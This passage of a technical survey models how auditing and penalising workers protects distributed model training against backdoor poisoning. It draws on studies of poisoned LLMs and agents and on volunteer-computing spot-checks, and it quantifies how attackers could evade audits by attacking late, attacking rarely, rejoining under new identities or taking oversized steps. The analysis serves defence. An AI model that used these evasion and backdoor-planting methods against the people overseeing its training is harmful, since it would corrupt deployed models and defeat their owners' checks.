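Seddik and colleagues report an overhead of 5.17 seconds on a run of 187.37 seconds, or 2.76%. This is close to the 3% that v × c gives for the *PoTS* check at v = 0.1, but they based their simulated audit on the 30% figure from *PoTS*, so the agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic.

The figures in the table are calculated rather than measured, using p = 0.5 and d = 0.9 and assuming independence. The last two columns give the overhead v × c for the *PoTS* check (c = 0.3) and for replaying single steps (c = 1).

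| Audit rate v | p′ | Malicious share if the owner discards caught updates | One update escapes | Ten updates all escape | Overhead at c = 0.3 | Overhead at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 99.1% | 91% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.488 | 95.5% | 63% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.476 | 91% | 39% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.388 | 0.437 | 77.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.355 | 55% | 0.25% | 15% | 50% |
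| 1 | 0.05 | 0.091 | 10% | under 0.001% | 30% | 100% |

The product v × c leaves out the overhead of making a run auditable. Xia and colleagues require the provider to train in a deterministic mode and record every step, which lengthened training by 13% to 50% for a 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the training texts. The recording in *Trusting What You Cannot See* added 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model, depending on how finely it divided the run into blocks. The provider incurs this overhead on every step, whether or not anyone audits it, and would presumably charge the owner for it. With a fixed overhead of 13%, halving the audit rate from 10% to 5% under full replay only reduces the total overhead from roughly 23% to 18%.

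Auditing a step can also take much more computation than the step itself. In one test by Xia and colleagues, an auditor selected ten steps from a 100-step run with a saved state every five steps. The auditor rejected the run at the eighth selected step. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because it had to start from saved states and sometimes check an earlier loss value as well. This took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, so an audit rate of 10% had already used 40% of the training time.

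The auditor also checks the steps it replays on the way to the selected one, which improves detection. Xia and colleagues calculate the effect for a run of 200 steps, five of them altered, with ten steps selected uniformly at random for auditing. The auditor has a 23% chance of selecting an altered step directly, but a 55% chance of replaying at least one. It replays about three steps per selection instead of one, so the audit covers about three times as much of the run.

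### Comparing tests by cost per detection

A cheap test with a modest detection rate can protect better than an expensive one that never misses, because the owner can afford to use it more often. If misses are independent, protection depends only on v × d, while the cost is v × c. Reaching a given value of v × d therefore costs that value times c/d, so the test with the lowest c/d gives the most detection for the money.

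For *PoTS* at its assumed values, c/d is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. For a full replay that never misses, it is 1. Catching 9% of malicious updates therefore takes 3% of the compute needed to replay every update with *PoTS*, and 9% with replay. This comparison depends on d = 0.9, which is unproven. At d = 0.5, *PoTS* would still need less compute than replay to catch the same share. The two would be equal at d = 0.3, and below that replay would need less.

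The ratio has two limitations. First, v cannot exceed 1, so a test with d = 0.9 cannot give an owner a 95% chance of catching a single update, however little compute it takes. Second, d differs between attacks, so a test with an excellent average ratio may be worthless against the one attack that matters.

Splitting the budget between *PoTS* and replay gives some protection against such blind spots. Suppose the owner can spend 10% of the training cost on audits, and replay never misses an attack, which is a generous assumption if the attacker can stay within replay's tolerance. If the whole budget goes to *PoTS*, the owner can audit a third of the updates, and an attack of ten updates escapes 2.8% of the time. If it all goes to replay, the same attack escapes 35% of the time. But if *PoTS* cannot detect the attack, an owner who relies on it alone will never catch it.

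The owner could instead check 20% of updates with *PoTS* and replay a different 4%, for the same total. An ordinary attack of ten malicious updates then escapes 8% of the time. An attack that is invisible to *PoTS* escapes 66% of the time if it takes ten updates, but 1.7% of the time if it takes 100. The split weakens protection against ordinary attacks, but without it the owner would have no protection against the invisible one.

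### Auditing every update

Auditing every update still lets some malicious ones through if detection is imperfect. At v = 1 and d = 0.9, a tenth of malicious updates pass, so p′ is 0.05 if half the workers are malicious. The owner pays ten times as much as at v = 0.1 and cuts the number of accepted malicious updates to about a ninth, from 455 to 50 in every 1,000 steps.

Whether auditing every update is worth the money depends on how many updates the attack needs. If misses are independent and one catch is enough to stop the attack, an attack of 100 updates has less than a 0.01% chance of escaping at v = 0.1, so auditing the other 90% of updates would gain almost nothing. For an attack that needs only one update, auditing every update lowers the chance of escape from 91% to 10%.

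Letting even 10% of malicious updates through is too much if the attacker can keep trying. A worker who is allowed to stay after each rejection needs ten attempts on average to get one malicious update past a test with d = 0.9, even if the owner audits every update. To stop that worker, the owner has to use a test that almost never misses or remove the worker after the first few catches.

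## How many missed updates does an attack need?

A single malicious update usually escapes detection, so partial auditing protects a model only if an attack needs several such updates to be accepted. The injection length, τ, is the number of malicious steps needed to make a backdoor work. The absorption length, π, is the number of consecutive honest steps that a working backdoor survives. The model's owner wants a large τ and a small π, but experiments show that the owner can't count on either.

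### Attacks that need one update

The oldest evidence comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), in which one malicious participant joined a single round of training and sent an update large enough to outweigh the honest ones when the server averaged them. The attack success rate jumped to almost 100% and then gradually fell, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. A participant that only poisoned its training data had no success in a single round.

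Those models were tiny by today's standards, with 2.7 million and 10 million parameters. An owner can also shrink or refuse oversized updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this kind of attack as highly effective but less realistic in practice.

Averaging forces a lone attacker to send a conspicuous update, but there is no averaging when workers take turns. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that even plain data poisoning immediately breaks a system that applies participants' updates directly to the shared model. A worker that returns changed weights could in principle train a backdoor for any length of time and submit the result as one step, so τ is 1 for this attacker. A larger τ is realistic only if something limits how far one step can move the weights, such as clipping every update.

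### Counting poisoned examples

Suppose the owner does limit each step, so that a malicious worker can only take ordinary steps on poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. 250 documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

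An owner who audits updates needs to know how many steps an attacker must corrupt, rather than how many documents. A smaller experiment by Souly and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. They resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from states saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through its original training. The new batches consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack worked well after about four batches, regardless of how much clean data the model had already seen. At an audit rate of 10% and a detection rate of 90%, four malicious updates would all go undetected 69% of the time.

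Poisoning only part of each batch required slightly more steps but fewer poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, an attacker can make each update milder, and therefore harder for an audit to detect, without submitting many more updates.

The number of malicious updates an attack needs also depends on the learning rate. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service. They used one example per step, so the number of poisoned examples was also the number of malicious steps. With 1,000 training examples, the attack needed 90 poisoned ones to succeed on more than 80% of triggered inputs at the lowest learning rate, but 20 at a rate 16 times as high. At the audit and detection rates above, there is a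 15% chance that 20 malicious updates all go undetected, and almost no chance that 90 do. An owner can therefore lower the learning rate so that an attack needs more updates, but this also slows honest training and probably the fading of any backdoor already in the model.

More complicated behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers backdoors that make an AI agent call software tools without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, because otherwise the model misbehaved without the trigger.

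Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text, about 100 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Given 32 attempts at each triggered prompt, their largest model ran the command at least once on 93% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with the other. The attack still worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

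So an owner has no single τ to put into a formula. Four updates were enough to make a model change language, and the attacks on agents might take many more. An owner who doesn't know what the attacker wants should assume the smaller number.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest training can gradually weaken a backdoor, an effect that Seddik and colleagues call backdoor absorption. In the 2018 federated experiments, backdoors planted in the very early rounds quickly disappeared, while those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the honest updates, which are large enough early in training to overwrite the backdoor but later mostly cancel out.

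Souly and colleagues also saw a backdoor fade slowly in Pythia. After five poisoned batches near the end of training, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each drop took longer than the last. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate of a different backdoor, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to near zero. Training against the bad behaviour worked much faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples that answered German questions in English reduced the language-switching backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the owner has to know or guess what the backdoor does to choose such examples.

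Attackers can also design backdoors to last. In *SPA* (2025), malicious clients attacked a federated model for 100 rounds, and the backdoor still worked on over 90% of triggered inputs more than 900 rounds later. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a new backdoor stayed strong after the malicious clients left, while older ones, including BadNets, gradually declined. Seddik and colleagues use a BadNets-type attack in their experiments, so their measurements of absorption may be too optimistic for newer attacks.

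Backdoors in language models can survive training on quite different material. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports 99–100% persistence after fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Hu and colleagues put their agents through three further stages of clean training, and the success rates after each stage were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues gave the attacker control of only one intermediate stage of a model split between several machines. The backdoor still succeeded in 60% of cases after safety training.

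The value of π also depends on what counts as a working backdoor. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), attack success dropped quickly to about 40% and then remained at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, it never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. For such a backdoor, π would be short if the threshold were 50%, but longer than the experiment if it were 20%.

Honest training can also restore a weakened backdoor, which a single value for π doesn't capture. The image backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues weakened after the attack, then regained strength during honest training. In one test in the continual fine-tuning paper, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67% when the later training left out data from the model's original task, and returned to 100% when the developers mixed clean data from that task back in.

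### Injection and absorption as a Markov chain

Seddik and colleagues combine τ and π in a Markov chain, a model that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. As before, the next worker is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q. The malicious workers cooperate and attack whenever they can.

Before the backdoor works, the model is in one of the injection states I₀, I₁, … up to I_(τ−1), numbered by the attackers' progress. A malicious step from I_(τ−1) makes the backdoor work and moves the model to A₀, the first absorption state. Each honest step then moves the model one state further, to A₁, A₂ and so on up to A_π, while any malicious step returns it to A₀. After π + 1 honest steps in a row, the backdoor stops working and the model returns to I_(τ−1), where a single malicious step can make the backdoor work again.

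How an honest step affects an unfinished attack is unknown. Seddik and colleagues calculate two extremes, one where an honest step preserves the attackers' progress and one where it erases all of it.

**Injection time.** If honest steps preserve progress, the attackers wait 1/p steps on average for each malicious turn and need τ turns, so planting the backdoor takes

τ / p

steps on average. If honest steps wipe out progress, the attackers need τ turns in a row. Let E_i be the average time to get i in a row. The attackers first have to get i − 1 in a row and then take one more step. With probability q that step is honest and they start again, so

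E_i = E_(i−1) + 1 + qE_i

and therefore E_i = (E_(i−1) + 1)/p. Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^τ, which adds up to

(1 − p^τ) / (q p^τ)

At p = 0.5, this is the same as tossing a coin until it lands heads τ times in a row. Five in a row takes 62 tosses on average, and ten in a row takes 2,046. If progress is preserved, the averages are only 10 and 20 steps.

**Absorption time.** The honest workers need π + 1 turns in a row, so the same formula applies with p and q exchanged:

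(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p q^(π+1))

At p = 0.5, a working backdoor lasts 126 steps on average if π = 5, and 4,094 if π = 10.

**Long-run share.** The backdoor then alternates between working and not working. If progress is preserved, the attackers need one malicious turn to revive it, which takes 1/p steps on average. If progress can be wiped out, they revive it at once if the next step is malicious. Otherwise they have to start from the beginning, so the average is 1 + q × (1 − p^τ)/(q p^τ), which simplifies to 1/p^τ. The long-run share of time with a working backdoor is

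absorption time / (absorption time + revival time)

This is the chance that the finished model has a working backdoor if the owner stops training at an arbitrary point in a long run. In a short run the chance can be lower, because the attackers may not have succeeded yet. For example, the chance of ten malicious turns in a row within 1,000 steps is just under 40% at p = 0.5.

When progress is fully preserved, the share simplifies to 1 − q^(π+1), the chance that at least one of the last π + 1 steps was malicious. This share doesn't depend on the injection length τ, so a large τ delays the first success but doesn't help the owner afterwards.

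Under the heading for the revival time, the main table in the paper by Seddik and colleagues mistakenly prints the full injection time, τ/p or (1 − p^τ)/(q p^τ). Its percentages use the correct revival times, 1/p and 1/p^τ. With τ = 10, π = 5 and progress wiped out, the printed times would give a share of 5.8% instead of the stated 11.0%. The published percentages are more cautious, but the lower figure would be correct if an absorbed backdoor left nothing behind. That assumption arguably suits this extreme case better, since it is odd for one honest step to erase an unfinished attack while six in a row leave a finished one almost intact.

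### What audits change in the chain

The audited figures below replace p with the effective malicious rate p′ in the formulas and assume no penalty for caught workers. As before, half the workers are malicious, v = 0.1 and d = 0.9, so p′ is 0.455. Seddik and colleagues don't report these figures.

| Effect of an honest step on an unfinished attack | Audits | Share with τ = 5, π = 10 | Share with τ = 10, π = 5 |
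|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves progress | None | 99.95% | 98.4% |
| Preserves progress | vd = 0.09 | 99.87% | 97.4% |
| Wipes out progress | None | 99.2% | 11.0% |
| Wipes out progress | vd = 0.09 | 97.1% | 3.0% |

Audits make a large difference only in the last column, when honest steps wipe out progress and the attack is long. With τ = 10, the average revival time rises from 1,024 to about 2,630 steps because all ten consecutive malicious updates have to escape, and the backdoor's lifetime falls from 126 to 82 steps. With τ = 5 and π = 10, audits increase the revival time from 32 to 51 steps and cut the lifetime from 4,094 to about 1,742. These changes are also large, but the backdoor still lasts 34 times as long as the attackers need to revive it.

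These figures assume the owner replaces every rejected update with a correct one. If the owner discards rejected updates instead, the share in the last case rises from 3.0% to 5.7%.

Whether honest steps preserve the attack's progress or wipe it out can matter more than auditing. With one worker in ten malicious, τ = 5, π = 10 and no audits, the backdoor works 68.6% of the time if honest steps preserve progress and 0.02% if they wipe it out. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that honest steps preserve it. Their attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, so up to four clean batches between poisoned ones did little to undo it. The 250 documents that backdoored their larger models were also spread thinly over entire training runs. An owner should therefore not rely on the low percentages in the last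 two rows.

Seddik and colleagues fitted τ = 2 and π = 27 to their own image classifier, counting a backdoor as working if it succeeds on at least half of triggered inputs. These values are worse for the owner than either example in the table. With half the workers malicious, the formula implies that a working backdoor lasts 537 million steps on average. Audits at vd = 0.09 reduce this to 53 million, still far longer than the training runs described here. Even if the owner audited every update, with d = 0.9, the model would contain a working backdoor 14% of the time if honest steps wiped out the attacker's progress, and 76% of the time if they preserved it.

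Having fewer attackers improves the outlook more than auditing does. If one worker in a hundred is malicious, the same τ and π give a share between 0.3% and 25% without audits. Auditing a tenth of the updates lowers the upper figure only to 23%. To lower the share further, the owner has to reduce p itself, so Seddik and colleagues add penalties for caught workers.

### If workers know when training ends

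Seddik and colleagues assume that malicious workers don't know how many training steps remain, an assumption they call the blind horizon. They warn that without it, attackers could wait and poison only the last steps before deployment, leaving no time for honest training to undo the backdoor.

In the chain with a fixed p, knowing when training ends would not raise the attackers' chance of success, because they already attack at every opportunity, including the last ones, and an extra malicious step never hurts them. Knowing the end helps when an early attack can reduce their later chances, for example if a caught worker gets less work afterwards. The attackers can then behave honestly until the last steps and keep their full chance of being selected.

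Suppose the attackers wait until the last 30 steps. Half the workers are malicious, τ is 2, π is 27, and the owner audits a tenth of the updates as before. Even if honest steps wipe out their progress, the attackers have a 99.4% chance of getting two malicious updates in a row past the owner. The owner catches an average of only 1.35 malicious updates in those 30 steps, too few for penalties to make much difference. The backdoor will almost certainly still work when training stops.

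Keeping the end of the run secret may be difficult. Seddik and colleagues argue that workers can't see it because the owner runs the schedule privately, but they also assume malicious workers have full access to the training recipe. A recipe normally includes the learning rate schedule, and many schedules reduce the rate towards zero by the final step. If the rate falls linearly to zero and has halved after 5,000 steps, the run will end at step 10,000. Sending each worker only the current rate doesn't solve this, because cooperating workers can compare the rates they receive.

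A falling learning rate gives some protection against late attacks. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model at a constant rate, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end were very effective. When the rate fell steadily, poisoning at the end had little effect because the last steps were small. But this protects the owner only against workers who use the prescribed rate. A malicious worker can take a larger step, which the owner can detect only by auditing that update or prevent by limiting the size of all updates.

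The owner could also compute the last steps itself. If π really is 27, 28 honest steps would bring the backdoor below the 50% threshold and take very little compute, though they wouldn't remove it. Against a backdoor like the one in *SPA*, which outlasted 900 rounds of honest training, the owner would have to do a large part of the training alone.

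## What does penalising caught workers add?

Audits alone change little if a caught worker loses one update and then gets as much work as before. If the owner also penalises the worker, by banning it or giving it a smaller share of the work, each catch limits the worker's later attacks.

### Banning caught workers

The basic mathematics of bans comes from volunteer computing. In *Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta (2001) considered a coordinator who splits a large calculation into independent jobs and hands them to volunteers, some of whom are saboteurs who deliberately return false results. The coordinator occasionally hands out a job whose answer is already known. If a volunteer gets it wrong, the coordinator bans them and discards everything they have submitted.

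Let p be the share of volunteers who are saboteurs, v the chance that a job is a spot-check, and n the number of jobs that each volunteer gets in a batch. A saboteur falsifies a share a of its results. It survives one job with probability 1 − va and the whole batch with probability (1 − va)ⁿ, so the share of false results at the end is

ap(1 − va)ⁿ / ((1 − p) + p(1 − va)ⁿ)

The denominator is the share of volunteers who remain. Sarmenta's spot-checks never miss a false result. For a test that sometimes misses one, vd replaces v, where d is the probability that the test detects a false result it checks.

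Suppose a fifth of the volunteers are saboteurs, a tenth of the jobs are spot-checks, and each volunteer gets 50 jobs. If saboteurs falsify everything, they have a 0.5% chance of surviving the batch, and only 0.13% of the final results are false, compared with 20% without checks. They do better by falsifying about one result in five, which raises the error rate to 1.7%. Sarmenta proves that no choice of a can push it above

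p / ((1 − p)vne)

where e is about 2.718. Here the limit is 1.8%. In simulations with 200 volunteers, bans kept the error rate to about 4.5% even when 70% of the volunteers were saboteurs.

The limit on the error rate falls as the batch length n grows, but the number of false results per saboteur does not. A saboteur's best plan is to falsify about 1/v results, however long the batch is, and an average of up to 1/(ve) false results then survive. At v = 0.1, that means ten attempts and an average of up to 3.7 surviving false results. This hardly matters in some calculations. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* gives the example of image rendering, where nobody would notice a few wrong pixels. But a handful of malicious updates can be enough to plant a backdoor, however long the training run is.

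Model training also makes it harder to discard a banned worker's results. Sarmenta's jobs are independent, so the coordinator can throw out one volunteer's answers and keep the rest. In training, every update builds on the ones before it. If 100 workers take turns, with v = 0.1 and d = 0.9, a malicious worker gets about ten malicious updates accepted before it is first caught, spaced about 100 steps apart. To remove them all, the owner would have to undo about 1,000 steps of everyone's work.

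Wong adds in *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* that bans take time to work, because the coordinator needs several rounds of audits to reduce the share of untrusted participants to an acceptable level. Results from the early rounds are the least reliable. Discarding every result from a banned participant wastes work, but auditing them all could take a lot of computation.

### Returning under a new name

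A ban is useful only if the banned worker does not return under a new identity. Sarmenta noted in 2001 that anyone could open a new Hotmail account within minutes, and that many internet users got a new network address each time they dialled up. Asking for a home address and telephone number would stop some saboteurs but would probably also turn away many honest volunteers.

To calculate the damage, Sarmenta assumed that saboteurs know when the coordinator has caught them and immediately rejoin. If they also leave voluntarily after l jobs under each name, the error rate can reach roughly

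p / (vl)

With the same numbers as before, this limit is 4% for saboteurs who stay for 50 jobs and 10% for those who stay for 20. If they do only one job under each name, 18% of the final results are false, because the coordinator catches a tenth of the false results as they arrive but has no earlier work to discard. A longer batch no longer helps, because the limit depends on l, not n.

Sarmenta suggested making newcomers wait until the next batch, so that saboteurs would gain nothing by leaving early. This works for short batches, but in long ones it wastes the computing power of honest newcomers. The coordinator could also keep sending jobs to a caught saboteur and quietly ignore the results. Sarmenta estimated, without a rigorous analysis, that this would cut the error rate by a factor of about e. A model owner who used this approach would have to pay for fake training steps.

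In another of Sarmenta's methods, the coordinator estimates the chance that a result is correct from the number of spot-checks the volunteer has passed. If a fifth of the volunteers may be saboteurs, the estimate for a newcomer starts at 80%. It rises to 96.7% after six passed checks and 99.9% after 200. If the estimate is below a set threshold, other volunteers repeat the job until enough of them agree.

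In simulations, this method reduced the error rate to below one in a million without any bans, even though saboteurs rejoined as soon as the coordinator caught them. It took a little over 2.5 times the original computation, while ordinary majority voting would have taken more than 32 times. Even 2.5 times is too much for training, where replaying every step only doubles the computation. But the principle that a new name should start with little trust also applies to the weights that Seddik and colleagues use.

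### Giving caught workers less work

In their 2026 paper, Seddik and colleagues reduce a caught worker's share of the work instead of banning it. Each worker i has a weight Wᵢ, and the owner picks workers at random in proportion to their weights. The probability that the next worker is malicious is therefore

p = (total malicious weight) / (total weight of all workers)

When an audit finds a malicious update, the owner multiplies that worker's weight by 1 − S, where S is the penalty fraction, and the weight never rises again. At S = 0.2, a weight of 1 drops to 0.8 after one catch, 0.64 after two, and about 0.11 after ten.

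Seddik and colleagues conclude that malicious weight and the probability of a successful attack both tend to zero as training continues. If p stayed constant, attackers in their Markov chain would have a working backdoor for a fixed share of the time. Penalties make p fall, so each step is slightly less favourable to the attackers than the last.

The conclusion holds in the limit under their assumptions, which include attackers who never stop attacking and audits that never reject honest work. But training runs are finite, and a result in the limit doesn't establish how long the owner has to wait.

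### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Seddik and colleagues tested the scheme by training ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Half of the 100 workers were malicious and added the trigger, a small pixel patch, to 30% of the images in their batches. The owner audited a tenth of the steps (v = 0.1) and reduced a caught worker's weight by a fifth (S = 0.2). The results are averages over ten runs.

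| Set-up | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trainer, no defence | 99.80% | 79.65% | 184.89 s |
| 100 workers, half malicious, no audits | 99.52% | 80.09% | 184.71 s |
| Same workers, with audits and penalties | 7.20% | 80.06% | 192.54 s |

Honest updates alone made almost no difference to the attack's final success rate. With audits and penalties, the rate fell to 7.20% and accuracy stayed at about 80%. Some of that 7.20% is probably ordinary error, since a model that misclassifies a fifth of clean images will sometimes predict the attacker's class anyway. The total time in the last row includes the 2.76% audit overhead.

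The effect is large and the overhead small, but the evidence is narrow. The experiment used one small model, one old type of attack, and a simulated audit with an assumed detection rate of d = 0.9. The audit was modelled on *PoTS*, which Seddik and colleagues had tested only on small language models. It never rejected an honest update, and no worker returned under a new name. Seddik and colleagues also don't report a run with audits but no penalties, so the experiment can't show how much the penalties contributed. Their formulas imply that audits alone would have left the backdoor working almost all the time.

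### How quickly does malicious selection fall?

Seddik and colleagues' penalty rule implies a slow collapse, though they describe it as rapid. The calculation below uses their settings, but they don't report these figures.

Let w be the average weight of the 50 malicious workers, and let each of the 50 honest workers keep a weight of 1. The owner picks a malicious worker with probability w/(1 + w) and catches it with probability vd. The catch removes Sw from that worker's weight, which lowers the average over all 50 by Sw/50. On average, therefore,

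dw/dt = −(vdS/50) × w² / (1 + w)

where t is the number of steps. Starting from w = 1, the solution satisfies

1/w − ln w = 1 + vdSt/50

After 1,000 steps, the right side of the equation is 1.36, so w is 0.84 and the probability of selecting a malicious worker is 0.46. After 10,000 steps, w is 0.30 and the probability is 0.23. By then the owner has caught each malicious worker about six times, but has also accepted about 3,000 malicious updates. The equation assumes that all malicious workers have equal weights. In practice, those with the highest weights are selected and penalised most often, so the probability falls slightly faster, to about 0.22 after 10,000 steps.

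A selection probability of 0.23 is still far too high to stop the attack. With the values that Seddik and colleagues fitted to their own classifier (τ = 2 and π = 27), the chain gives a working backdoor more than 99% of the time, whether honest steps preserve an unfinished attack or wipe it out. That share would fall to half after roughly 30,000 steps if honest steps wipe out an unfinished attack, and after roughly 100,000 if they preserve it.

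These figures don't fit the measured 7.20%. If 99% of runs ended with a working backdoor, average attack success would be at least about 50%, the threshold for counting a backdoor as working. Yet the graph for runs of 10,000 steps shows attack success quickly falling below that threshold and staying there.

A harsher penalty would explain a faster fall in the malicious workers' weight. If each catch reduced every malicious worker's weight by a fifth, instead of only the caught worker's, the equation would no longer contain the factor of 50. The table compares these two rules with a ban on caught workers.

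| Steps | Caught worker loses a fifth | All malicious workers lose a fifth | Caught worker banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.006 | almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0006 | almost 0 |

The second rule would leave a working backdoor at most 13% of the time after 10,000 steps, which is compatible with the 7.20%. But an owner could not apply it without already knowing which workers belong to the malicious group. The second rule also fits another of the paper's results poorly. Seddik and colleagues report near-maximal attack success in runs of 1,000 steps with the same audits and penalties when half the workers are malicious. By step 1,000, the second rule would have reduced the share of time with a working backdoor to between 16% and 78%, while the first would have left it close to 100%.

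So neither rule explains both results. The simulation may have used a different rule from the paper's, or the fitted chain may overestimate how long a backdoor survives once attackers get fewer turns. The simulation code would show which rule it used. Until someone checks it or repeats the experiment, an owner shouldn't count on a few thousand steps being enough.

### Why the decline slows down

Once w is small, the equation is approximately dw/dt = −(vdS/50)w², and its solution falls as 1/t. With these settings, the probability of selecting a malicious worker is roughly 2,800 divided by the number of steps, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps.

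The penalties reduce a malicious worker's weight more and more slowly. A worker with a lower weight gets fewer turns, so the owner has fewer chances to catch it, and each catch removes a fifth of a smaller weight. Malicious updates keep arriving, and the owner would accept more than 5,000 of them between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. These would be so far apart that honest training could probably erase most backdoors before the next malicious update, but not a backdoor that lasts a thousand steps or more.

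Penalties also take longer to work in a larger community. With 1,000 workers instead of 100, half of them malicious, each worker gets a tenth as many turns, and malicious selection would still be 0.46 after 10,000 steps. The number of audits per worker is therefore a better guide than the length of the run to whether penalties will work in time.

Banning doesn't slow down in this way, because uncaught malicious workers keep their full weight and continue to get turns, so the owner keeps catching them. After about 5,000 steps, the owner would almost certainly have banned all 50. Each would have had about ten malicious updates accepted before being banned, or around 500 in total. Banning therefore limits the damage but can't prevent a backdoor that needs only a few updates, though it gives honest training a chance to remove the backdoor afterwards.

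### Attackers who hold back

These calculations assume that malicious workers attack at every opportunity. The owner only penalises workers it catches, so a worker that stops attacking keeps its weight. If a malicious group knows when training ends, it can wait until the last steps to attack, as described earlier, and the penalties will have no effect.

Attackers can benefit from attacking less often even if they don't know when training will end. In the chain with π = 27, a working backdoor survives 27 honest steps in a row, so a cooperating group has no reason to attack every other step. Suppose it attacks about once every 20 steps and computes honestly otherwise. Over 10,000 steps it makes around 500 attacks, and the owner catches 45 of them, or fewer than one per malicious worker. Malicious selection falls only to about 0.45. If honest steps preserve an unfinished attack, the backdoor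 works about 94% of the time, because a single accepted update restores it whenever it stops working.

A ban is more effective against this group, but not sufficient. The 45 catches would remove 45 of the 50 malicious workers by step 10,000. The remaining five would have about a tenth of the turns, which is still enough to attack once every 20 steps for a while longer. The group could also respond to its losses by attacking less often or waiting.

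Sarmenta saw a similar problem with earned trust. Saboteurs who know how many jobs remain can behave well at first and falsify more towards the end, when the coordinator trusts them most and they have the least to lose from a ban. Sarmenta suggested raising the rate of spot-checks as the end approaches, or counting only a limited number of passed checks so that a long honest record could not earn unlimited trust. Under the scheme of Seddik and colleagues, a good record doesn't raise a worker's weight, so patient attackers neither gain nor lose turns by waiting.

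### Penalties for honest workers

Real audits sometimes reject honest updates, and the owner can't tell these rejections from real catches. Honest workers therefore lose weight too, only more slowly. With equal numbers of honest and malicious workers, the two declines eventually balance when the malicious selection probability reaches

r / (r + d)

At that point both groups lose weight at the same relative rate, so the shares stop changing. Malicious selection then tends to a minimum set by the false rejection rate, rather than to zero as in the theory of Seddik and colleagues. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.1%, the minimum is 0.11%, and the chain with τ = 2 and π = 27 gives a working backdoor up to about 3% of the time. At r = 1.1%, the rate Su and colleagues measured using limits from a different dataset, the minimum is 1.2%, and the backdoor could work up to 27% of the time.

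Only a very long run gets near these minimums. Over 10,000 steps at r = 0.1%, the owner would wrongly penalise an honest worker less than once on average. The harm is more likely to fall on a few honest workers with unusual hardware, who may fail audits repeatedly and gradually stop getting work.

False rejections matter more if the owner bans workers at the first failed audit. In 10,000 steps, each honest worker would undergo about 19 audits, and at r = 0.1% about 2% of honest workers would be banned. After half a million steps, the expected number of wrongful bans would reach 50, enough to remove every honest worker.

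An owner could instead ban workers at their second failed audit. If errors are independent, which is doubtful for workers with unusual hardware, this would reduce the share of honest workers banned in 10,000 steps from about 2% to less than 0.02%. But each malicious worker would get about 20 malicious updates accepted before being banned, instead of ten.

Comparing workers' results with each other creates another risk for honest participants. Wong notes that if a coordinator rejects all results from anyone who submits a single mismatched answer, a saboteur can exploit the rule by causing mismatches. Penalties are therefore safer when the owner replays the disputed step than when it relies on another worker's result.

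### New names and starting weights

Weight penalties are even easier to escape than bans if newcomers start with full weight. A caught worker whose weight has dropped to 0.8 can leave, register again and start at 1. If every malicious worker does this after each catch, the chance of selecting a malicious worker stays at 0.5, and the penalties give the owner no more protection than audits alone. Seddik and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a fixed group of 100 workers.

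The owner can give newcomers a low starting weight and raise it as they pass audits, in line with Sarmenta's idea of earned trust. A caught worker then loses any weight it has earned if it rejoins as a newcomer. But honest newcomers also get little work at first. At an audit rate of 10%, they would need about 200 turns to pass 20 audits. With 100 equally weighted workers, that would take about 20,000 steps, longer than the whole CIFAR-10 experiment, and a lower starting weight would make it take longer still.

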